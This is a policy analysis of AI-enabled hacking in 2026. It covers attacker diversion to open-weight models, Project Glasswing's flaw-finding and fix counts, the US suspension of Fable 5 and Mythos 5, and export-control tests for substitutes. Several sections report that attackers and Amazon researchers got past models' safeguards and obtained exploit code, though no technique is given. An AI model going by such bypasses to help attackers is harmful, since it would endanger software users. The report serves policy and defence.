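The lower price of open-weight models should attract attackers who pay for their tokens, but not those who use stolen keys. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike concluded from the same four groups that the main barrier to larger attacks is the "token budget", what an attacker can spend on running the model, rather than engineering skill. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that Vapor Panda used roughly 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone in one intrusion. At illustrative prices per million tokens, those would cost $7,000 on a closed model at $5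 and $700 on an open-weight model at 50 cents, but an attacker with a stolen key would pay nothing in either case.

The cost of hardware explains little, because attackers can pay a hosting company for each request, as they would with a closed model.

Habit and convenience probably matter too. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts, 80% of which misused Claude Code, so many attackers already know that tool well. But Yu and colleagues ran a DeepSeek model inside Claude Code in their hacking trial. An attacker can likewise change models without learning a new program, so habit seems more likely to delay a switch than to prevent it.

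Refusals do not seem to have driven these attackers away either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. Yet all four of CrowdStrike's groups got past closed models' safeguards and kept using those models. Claude's records would not include attackers who left for good after a refusal, so this comparison omits the people most likely to have switched.

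Attackers' use of stolen access and the difficulty of observing private use probably explain more of the pattern than habit does. Model quality seems to matter most for long attacks. The records are too sparse to show how much each factor contributes.

### The October 2026 disclosures

In late October 2026, developers disclosed so many serious software flaws within a few days that commentators called it "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. GitLab, a program for storing and managing source code, had a flaw dating back to 2014 that received the maximum severity rating. Le Fil IA reports that the number of flaws published each month had risen from about 4,000 to 15,000 since April.

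Two security teams using closed models, one GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Gemini 4 Argon, found the PHP2Shell flaws and built exploits for them (Silcock, 2026, *Is this the new cyber normal?*). A 2024 audit had already reported one of the two flaws, but PHP's maintainers set it aside, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

Details of PHP2Shell leaked before the fix was ready, and attackers were exploiting it by the time the fix came out on 21 October. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution (Dowling, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*, 2026). Someone also tried to use the GitLab flaw against the developers of Alpine Linux, a free operating system (The Hacker News, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026).

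Nothing in these accounts connects the attacks to an open-weight model. The attackers may have used one, a closed model, or only the leaked details. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that GLM-5.3 can turn published fixes into exploits, so an open-weight model could have helped, but that isn't evidence that one did. The week also looked worse than it was, because only about four of the 16 major incidents happened then, by AI researcher Joshua Achiam's count. The others were discovered earlier and disclosed that week.

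Vapor Panda's attacks took place in the same month, and the group clearly used DeepSeek for much of the work. It's harder to say how many of the break-ins depended on DeepSeek, because the group has been active since 2021, long before such tools existed, and it had a second model available.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become open-weight in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that, more than a month after its release, little seemed to have changed. After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" may understate a turbulent and expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works. He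 also points out that an exploit is only one step towards harm. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious page.

A quiet month is weak support for Lambert's original claim, because attacks can take months to become public. CrowdStrike's findings about the four groups became public roughly two to five months after the attacks. At that pace, September attacks using GLM-5.3 would become public between November and February. Some cases surface much faster. CrowdStrike published its report on Vapor Panda 12 days after the activity it observed began. The October disclosures don't refute Lambert's claim either, since the best-documented discoveries came from closed models. A series of successful attacks that needed a model as capable as GLM-5.3 would be stronger evidence against it.

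### A crackdown on drug ingredients

Economists have measured displacement much better in the drug trade. In mid-1995, the US government shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine in the country. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects, mainly in California.

| Measure | Change | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
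| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly recovered within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Nearly recovered within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Nearly recovered within 18 months |

The crackdown still had a benefit while suppliers were replacing the lost ingredients. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then rose steadily back to their previous level over 18 months, it prevented about as many as would normally occur in four and a half months.

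Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. A restriction on an AI model could likewise reduce use of that model without reducing attacks, so a regulator should measure both.

The comparison with drug makers fails in two important ways. Attackers can keep using a model once they have downloaded it, whereas drug makers need a constant supply of ingredients. Attackers also don't have to find new suppliers, as drug makers did, because open-weight models are already available. For tasks that those models do well, attackers might recover from losing access in days.

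For tasks that no open-weight model can do, a restriction might work for longer than the drug crackdown did. Criminals can find another chemical supplier, but very few could train a model like Mythos 5, so most would have to wait for a developer to publish one.

### Data that would measure diversion

AI companies could start by tracking the people whose accounts they ban. They already look for those who return, as Anthropic did with the Chinese-speaking group in the table. If companies compared payment details, devices and lists of targets with each other, they could also find people who moved to a rival.

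Suppose a company bans 100 attackers. Forty return to the same model, 15 move to a rival's closed model, 10 are found using an open-weight model, and 35 disappear. The 40 who returned never really lost access, so diversion is the share of the other 60 who switched to another model. At least 25 did, which puts diversion at 42% or more. If all 35 who disappeared are running downloaded models, diversion is 100%. Better tracking by closed providers cannot narrow that range much, because they cannot tell whether an attacker who disappeared has stopped or is using a model privately.

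Tools recovered from attacks could help with the missing 35. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs of prompts taken from attackers' computers. If investigators published the model and date of each request, a regulator could see what attackers switched to after a known ban. They should also record whether each request went to the developer, a hosting company or a private copy. Biasini's analysis covers cloud-based AI, so a similar study would have to look for downloaded models too.

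Attackers sometimes reveal their other tools. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people running an influence operation who had ChatGPT write and polish their internal work reports. Such documents could show which other models a group uses.

Companies that host open-weight models have records that nobody else has. After a large ban, they could count the new customers whose requests resemble the banned activity and compare that number with the count from the weeks before. This would miss attackers who run models on their own machines. Checking requests would also intrude on many honest customers, so hosts should probably share only totals.

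These measurements all need a comparison group, because attackers also change models for other reasons. If 30% of banned attackers start using an open-weight model within a month, but so do 20% of similar attackers who kept their access, the ban accounts for only about 10 percentage points. Similar attackers who kept their access are hard to find, since companies normally ban everyone they catch. If groups lose access on different dates, researchers could instead compare those already banned with those not yet banned.

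## What two restrictions in 2026 showed

Nobody has tracked where attackers went after losing access to a model, but two restrictions in 2026 provide some evidence on what defenders gain and lose. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to vetted partners. In June, the company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because of a government order.

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
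|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | US Commerce Department |
| Who went without | Everyone outside about 50 organisations, or about 200 after June's expansion | Everyone |
| How long | From 7 April; the public got Fable 5 nine weeks later | 18 days, or 14 for the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back |
| Closest closed alternatives | GPT-5.5, from April | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| Closest open-weight alternatives | GLM-5.3, from 28 August | Kimi K2.7, and GLM-5.2 from 16 June |

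### What Project Glasswing found

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it wrote that other models would soon have similar hacking ability. The project was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before then. Twelve technology and financial companies and about 40 other organisations had access at launch, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

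Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. This suggests that the restricted model is much better at finding flaws than an older public model, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic does not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed in total.

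More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Its models list candidate flaws, outside security firms check some of them, and Anthropic reports them to the people who maintain each program. Anthropic publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) recorded the number of fixes for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Garrity (2026) recorded the figures for early September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

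| Date | Candidate flaws | Fixed | Roughly comparable model by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight, days later) |

How long the head start lasted depends on which models count as substitutes. AISI tested GPT-5.5 about three weeks after Glasswing began. The model completed the 32-step simulated attack in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On expert-level tasks, it scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview had a larger lead on Epoch AI's later index, but by either measure defenders outside Glasswing soon had a fairly good alternative.

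Attackers had to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use GPT-5.5, so the better date for the end of the defenders' head start is 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. By that measure, the head start lasted nearly five months. In that time, maintainers fixed about 421 flaws, or 1.6% of the candidates.

### Why maintainers fixed so few

The models found flaws much faster than people could check them. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the pace.

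Reported flaws then have to wait for a maintainer to fix them. Of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported by November, maintainers had fixed 12%. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already getting too many poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Between May and November, they fixed about 23 of the flaws Anthropic reported each week. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years.

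Some of those 4,458 are not real flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34, finding that 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Curl is only one program, and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. But Anthropic's 94.2% is generous, because it counts bugs somebody had already reported and bugs the maintainer will probably never fix.

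Claude also overrated the severity of the flaws. Among those with ratings from both Claude and maintainers in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

Even the number of fixes is in dispute. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calls the results "a staggering failure". In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The ledger probably undercounts, since VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic. In early September, when the ledger showed 202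 fixes, using its count would make the head start look about half as productive.

Companies fix their own software much faster than open-source maintainers fix theirs. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. So the open-source figures are a poor guide to how much the Glasswing partners fixed in their own products. The speed of fixing seems to depend more on who owns the code than on which model finds the flaw.

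### What the head start was worth

A fix prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have exploited the flaw. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded 14 newly exploited flaws for every 1,000 newly published ones (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). At that rate, attackers would have exploited about six of the 421 flaws fixed by early September.

The estimate of six could be too low, because the rate comes from a period when few attackers had a model as good as Mythos Preview. It could also be too high, because other people would have fixed some of these flaws anyway. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reported that in one batch of 18 curl flaws, AISLE had found six and Mythos Preview had found one.

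Counting flaws also gives each one equal weight. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Fixing that flaw may have prevented more harm than fixing hundreds of the others.

By November, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the dangerous flaws before attackers could use them. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what attackers would have found without Glasswing.

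The clearer result is that the length of the delay was not the main limit on what defenders achieved. At 23 fixes a week, one more month would have added about 100 open-source fixes. Doubling the number of people who check and fix reports could have added more than 400 over the same five months. A regulator considering a restriction should therefore ask who will do the repairs, and perhaps pay them.

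Anthropic has since changed the programme in that direction. In August it committed $35 million in free Claude use to organisations that help open-source maintainers, SecurityWeek reported. It also began using Mythos 5 to run Claude Security, which lists flaws in code that customers own and suggests fixes. Customers cannot give the model their own instructions, so many more defenders can benefit from a restricted model without attackers getting a general hacking tool. The flaws it finds are in companies' own code, where fixes come quickly.

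### Why the government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June order began with researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Within days of Fable 5's launch on 9 June, they found a way past some of its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. He then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models were a concern. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

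At 1 p.m. the next day, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., requiring government approval before any foreign national could use the models. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

Officials gave several reasons, mostly through the press or on social media:

- David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, by this account, and the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted the model back once Anthropic had fixed it (Tom's Hardware and Fortune (2026) both carried the post).
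- If American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.
- An official told Axios that Mythos had set a bar which no other company's model surpassed. The government wanted to review anything at that level first, so that it could strengthen its own systems.
- A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, which had dismissed the finding as isolated.

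Officials also distrusted the way Anthropic chose its partners. They had approved 111 organisations to get Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

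Wanting time to strengthen government systems is a serious argument for delay, and Anthropic had made the same argument for Glasswing. Anthropic had also given officials some reason to worry. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos. It released Fable 5 less than three weeks later, after doubling the staff working on the problem.

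The administration's political dispute with Anthropic makes the government's motives harder to judge. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Senator Mark Warner, who favours rules for advanced AI, questioned whether national security was the real reason for the decision.

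### What Anthropic and the experts replied

Anthropic's account differs from Sacks's. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times, and nobody had objected. The letter did not explain the danger, and officials had described only one narrow way past the safeguards. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without anyone bypassing safeguards. It argued that if every finding like this led to a recall, no leading developer could release a model.

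Both sides seem to agree that Amodei declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but they disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem first. An official told Axios that the two sides had talked for hours early on Friday, while Anthropic's source said the 90-minute deadline was the first warning.

The experts sent their open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on 14 June. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it had 76 signatures by the next morning. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese models were only months behind.

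One signatory, the security executive Katie Moussouris, had read the Amazon research, which Anthropic provided. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that she concluded the model had done ordinary defensive work, the kind defenders most need from AI.

The letter goes further than Anthropic does. In the post announcing Fable 5's return, Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws "more effectively than any other model". The experts were probably right about finding flaws, but the ExploitBench results suggest that that summer's open-weight models were far worse at exploiting them.

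### How much Anthropic's comparison proves

Anthropic gave the disputed tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

For these outputs, then, Fable 5's counterfactual uplift was about zero. Kimi K2.7 matters most here, because it is the open-weight one.

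But all eight models can do the task, so it cannot show which of them is best. The comparison shows that attackers could get from other models what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, but not that those models can do everything Fable 5 can, which Anthropic does not claim either.

Officials could reasonably have worried that if Amazon needed only a few days to find a minor gap, a determined attacker might find a major one. Anthropic answers that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a general method of unlocking Fable 5's hacking abilities, and none had found one. Such a method is therefore probably hard to find, but Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find one.

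A better test would use the same gap in the safeguards on tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do, such as the last stage of ExploitBench. If Fable 5 still refused or failed, the gap would be as harmless as Anthropic believes. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, and that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Anthropic has not published the number of attempts, the false alarms or the results on harder tasks.

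Anthropic also had a lot to gain from this result, because its newest products were offline while it prepared to go public at a valuation of $965 billion. The finding is still fairly credible, since Amazon and the government had the same report and could easily have run the tasks on Kimi K2.7 themselves.

### A scale for judging gaps in safeguards

The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed on how serious a gap has to be before a company or government should act. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four parts:

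| Part | What it measures | When the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs many retries and skilled prompting |
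| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted researcher knows it |

The scores add up to a severity level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The assessors can raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but cannot lower it. If a finding scores zero for capability gain, it gets level 0 and the assessors skip the other three scores.

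Anthropic's example uses Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a very widely used piece of software. Suppose somebody gets past a model's safeguards and the model finds this flaw. In December 2021, if no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large and the finding serious. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would add no capability. The scoring would stop there, even if the technique for getting past the safeguards worked on the first try and everyone knew about it.

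Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would also score zero for capability gain and be rated level 0. Under this scale, it would not have justified a suspension.

Scoring capability gain first is sensible, because it is the same thing as counterfactual uplift. But a finding can get a zero too easily. If researchers try a technique only on simple flaws, other models will match the results, and the scoring will stop before anyone tries the technique on something hard. Assessors should have to test it on difficult tasks before they can give a zero.

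They also need to check whether the alternative's own safeguards would block the request. Each score should include a date, because a technique that unlocked Mythos 5's skill at network attacks would have helped an attacker much more in June than after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Whether 18 days made a difference

The Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to return Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to close the gap, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

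Nobody has shown that the suspension affected the number of attacks, and the available data are unlikely to show an effect. VulnCheck counted 495 flaws that attackers newly exploited in the first half of 2026, or about 49 in an average 18 days. Chance would typically move that number by seven either way. An analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the suspension changed the number by about 20, or 40%. The real threshold is higher because attacks come in clusters. In that half-year, evidence of exploitation also tended to appear late, at a median of 80 days after a flaw's publication.

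An effect that large was never plausible, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, most attackers had never had access to Mythos 5, and all the other models they were using stayed online. Anthropic later found no malicious cyber activity on either model up to August. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, found that most AI use in attacks during those six months added to existing methods rather than replacing them. A regulator judging by 18 days of attack statistics would see no benefit even from a very effective restriction.

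The effect on defence was probably small too, at least for open-source software. In late May, maintainers already had about 1,500 reported flaws to fix, and Anthropic had thousands more waiting for review. At 23 fixes a week, maintainers would fix about 58 flaws in 18 days. All of those could come from the existing backlog, so losing a tool that finds more flaws would do little harm in that time.

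Companies that fix their own code quickly may have lost more. Access returned at different times, which offers a small chance to measure this. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that more than 100 US companies and agencies got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. Other partners waited longer. Anthropic could compare how many flaws each group fixed per week before, during and after the gap. The groups differ in other ways, and the gap may be too short to show much, but no other data from the suspension comes as close to an experiment.

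OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 complicates any such comparison. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch to vetted partners in late June, so some defenders had no access to two new models at once.

### Who kept access

Glasswing withheld Mythos Preview from attackers and most defenders, but gave it to the defenders whose software mattered most. Other defenders could still use Opus, GPT-5.5 or a specialist system like AISLE's. Phil Venables, a former Google Cloud security chief, told Axios that companies upset about not having Mythos could run one of those on their code and find plenty of flaws to worry about.

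The June order took Mythos 5 from the vetted partners as well. They lost less than the open letter implies, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. The partners should still have had Mythos Preview, so they lost only the improvement from that model to Mythos 5, which they had used for just three days. Over six months the loss would have been much larger, because they would have fallen further behind what the best model could find.

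The government could have suspended only Fable 5, the publicly available version that Amazon's report was about, and left Mythos 5 with the partners, perhaps after removing any it distrusted. That would have addressed its stated fear of foreign attackers getting past the public model's safeguards, with little harm to defenders. Officials adopted roughly this arrangement on 26 June, two weeks after the order, when they let the first US organisations have Mythos 5 back while Fable 5 stayed offline.

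## How export law, regulation and company policies count substitutes

Critics of the June 2026 suspension argued that other models, including a Chinese one, could do the work that had worried officials. Since the Cold War, US export law has had a procedure for judging such arguments, called a *foreign availability* assessment. A company can use it to ask the government to drop a control on a product because foreign buyers can get something as good elsewhere.

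### The foreign availability test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, carries out these assessments. BIS's *Part 768* lists four criteria, and a foreign product has to meet all of them:

1. It is available in fact, meaning that the country in question makes it or can get it from another country.
2. It comes from a non-US source, outside US jurisdiction.
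3. It exists in sufficient quantity to make the US control ineffective.
4. It is of comparable quality, judged by its function, technical approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

A downloadable model easily meets the first criterion. BIS accepts evidence such as sales receipts, advertisements and shipping documents for ordinary goods, and the download page should be enough for GLM-5.2.

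Chinese models also come from a non-US source, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Reflection AI's Beam do not, although attackers abroad can download them just as easily. GPT-5.5, the closest rival to Mythos Preview last spring, wouldn't count either. Excluding American products makes sense when the government can restrict those too. But it can't take back American weights that people have already downloaded, so the test leaves out real substitutes when applied to open-weight models.

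To judge quantity, BIS looks at factors such as production rates, stocks and spare factory capacity. A foreign factory that makes ten machine tools a year can't supply an army, but people can copy a model's weights without limit, so one release is enough for everyone. The hardware to run the model could still be scarce. A government short of chips might run a few copies but not thousands, and BIS would then have to count computing power instead of copies.

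Comparable quality is much harder to judge. BIS accepts comparisons by independent laboratories, so tests by AISI or CAISI would be good evidence. The answer would still depend on how officials described the purpose of the control. Kimi K2.7 was comparable if they suspended Fable 5 to stop it from finding simple flaws, but judging by their ExploitBench scores, the open-weight models of that summer were not comparable if the purpose was to prevent complete attacks.

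The test also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas the harm a restriction prevents depends on how much better the restricted model is. Suppose attackers succeed 6% of the time with the restricted model and 5.5% with a foreign one. If officials decide that the two are not comparable, they keep the full control, even though it lowers attackers' success rate by only half a percentage point.

The process is also slow. The Commerce Secretary has up to four months to decide on a company's claim and up to another month to publish the result. Open-weight models improve so quickly that a new one could easily make the evidence out of date before the decision.

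Even when a foreign product meets all four criteria, the President can keep the control for six months on national security grounds. The government must then negotiate with the supplying country to end the product's availability. If the talks are making progress, the President can extend the control by up to another 12 months. After that, BIS keeps the control only to the extent that the talks have succeeded.

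Talks can't remove copies of a model that people already have, but they could prevent the next release. China's draft export controls from October might prevent it without talks, if officials apply them to published weights.

### The legal basis of the June directive

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish its order to Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) later described two grounds for the order, the power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the power to require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Foreign availability was not among the grounds, and nothing public suggests that officials assessed it.

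Anthropic could hardly have used the procedure in time. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, following a review of national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The procedure is also badly out of date. The list of "controlled countries" in Part 768 still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now US allies. Part 768 rests on the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress repealed in 2018 through the Export Control Reform Act. The newer law contains a weaker version of the same idea. When officials identify emerging technologies to control, they must consider how far other countries have developed them and how well controls would limit their spread. The same section of the law gives the power to impose interim controls, so one could reasonably expect officials to have considered Kimi K2.7.

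A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had long advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. Without that power, the government could stop a company from sending a closed model's weights abroad, but not from letting foreigners use the model through a website. Attackers normally use closed models remotely, so controlling only the weights would prevent little misuse.

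### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried a faster way of counting substitutes. On 13 January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The rule exempted open weights and any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

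WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that "powerful" referred to the number of operations used to train a model. The control started at 10²⁶ operations, or at the level of the largest open-weight model if that was higher. The National Law Review wrote that this allowed the threshold to "float upwards". For example, if somebody published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer be controlled.

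The design avoided two faults of the foreign availability test. It counted American open-weight models, and the threshold moved without a four-month assessment.

The rule's weakness was that it compared models by training operations, and a model can equal another that took far more operations to train, as Kimi K2.5 nearly did with GPT-5. If an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations matched a closed one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, the rule would still have controlled the closed model. It would also have exempted closed models that were much better at hacking than a mediocre open-weight model, if the open-weight model had taken more operations to train. The rule would not have controlled GPT-5 if the estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ training operations is right.

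The rule never had much effect. When BIS issued it, officials believed no existing model met the conditions for control. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

A regulator could keep the floating threshold but base it on scores on dangerous tasks, such as AISI's cyber ranges, instead of training operations. The threshold would then move more slowly, because someone would have to test each new open-weight model. But even a month's delay, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much shorter than a foreign availability assessment.

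### Current rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. Williams and colleagues think Commitment 6 of the Code, which covers security measures, lets a developer take open-weight models into account when deciding how well to secure its own model. The comparison makes sense for security, since a thief gains little by stealing weights when better ones are free.

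They find it less clear whether a developer can use the same comparison to justify weakening its safety measures, which come under Commitment 5. Refusal training and filters matter much more against ordinary attackers, who use a model without stealing it. Özcan and colleagues explain that, for developers of open-weight models, the Code puts more emphasis on pre-release safeguards, documentation and user warnings because these models are so difficult to monitor after release.

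The voluntary US scheme from June 2026 gives the government early access to advanced models. According to The Next Web, it reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones so far. Early review seems more important for open-weight models. A developer can still fix or withdraw a closed model if officials find a problem after release, but reviewing an open-weight model is useful mainly before release. By testing both kinds, officials would also learn how much restricting the closed one could achieve.

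Some proposals in Congress would not compare a model with its substitutes. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes repeated bills that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release. Under such a test, a model could fail even if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could eventually publish the technical characteristics that make a model subject to export controls, instead of sending private letters to individual companies. Officials and outside researchers could then check whether an open-weight model already has those characteristics.

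### When a rival's model lets a company relax its safeguards

Several AI companies' safety policies take substitutes into account. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety policies, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six considered, or seemed to consider, competitors' models. The table shows the wording in force at that time.

| Company | When a competitor's model matters | Consequence or condition |
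|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if this adds no meaningful risk, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the other developer |
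| Google DeepMind | Public models with weaker security have similar capabilities | It may change the recommended level of security |
| Meta | The harm could happen without Meta's model | The model does not reach Meta's "critical" threshold |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already provide the capability | The comparison is one part of the risk assessment |
| Amazon | Existing tools, possibly including other models, already provide the help | The model may not reach Amazon's danger threshold |

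Companies added most of these clauses within about a year. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and the company broadened that exception in October 2024. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's first policies did not mention competitors, but both companies added such clauses in early 2025. Google DeepMind then removed one of its references to other developers' behaviour in September 2025.

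Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses in much the same way. If attackers can already use an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, stronger safeguards on one more model protect few people. In the invented example from earlier, attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and safeguards stop three quarters of them from getting usable help. Removing the safeguards would cause 15 more successful attacks a month if attempts succeed 6% of the time with the company's model and 4% with the substitute, but none if both models reach 6%.

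The result depends on how "comparable" is defined. A substitute at 5% may seem comparable, but removing the safeguards would still add 7.5 successful attacks a month. The calculation also assumes that every blocked attacker already switches to the substitute, though some may not.

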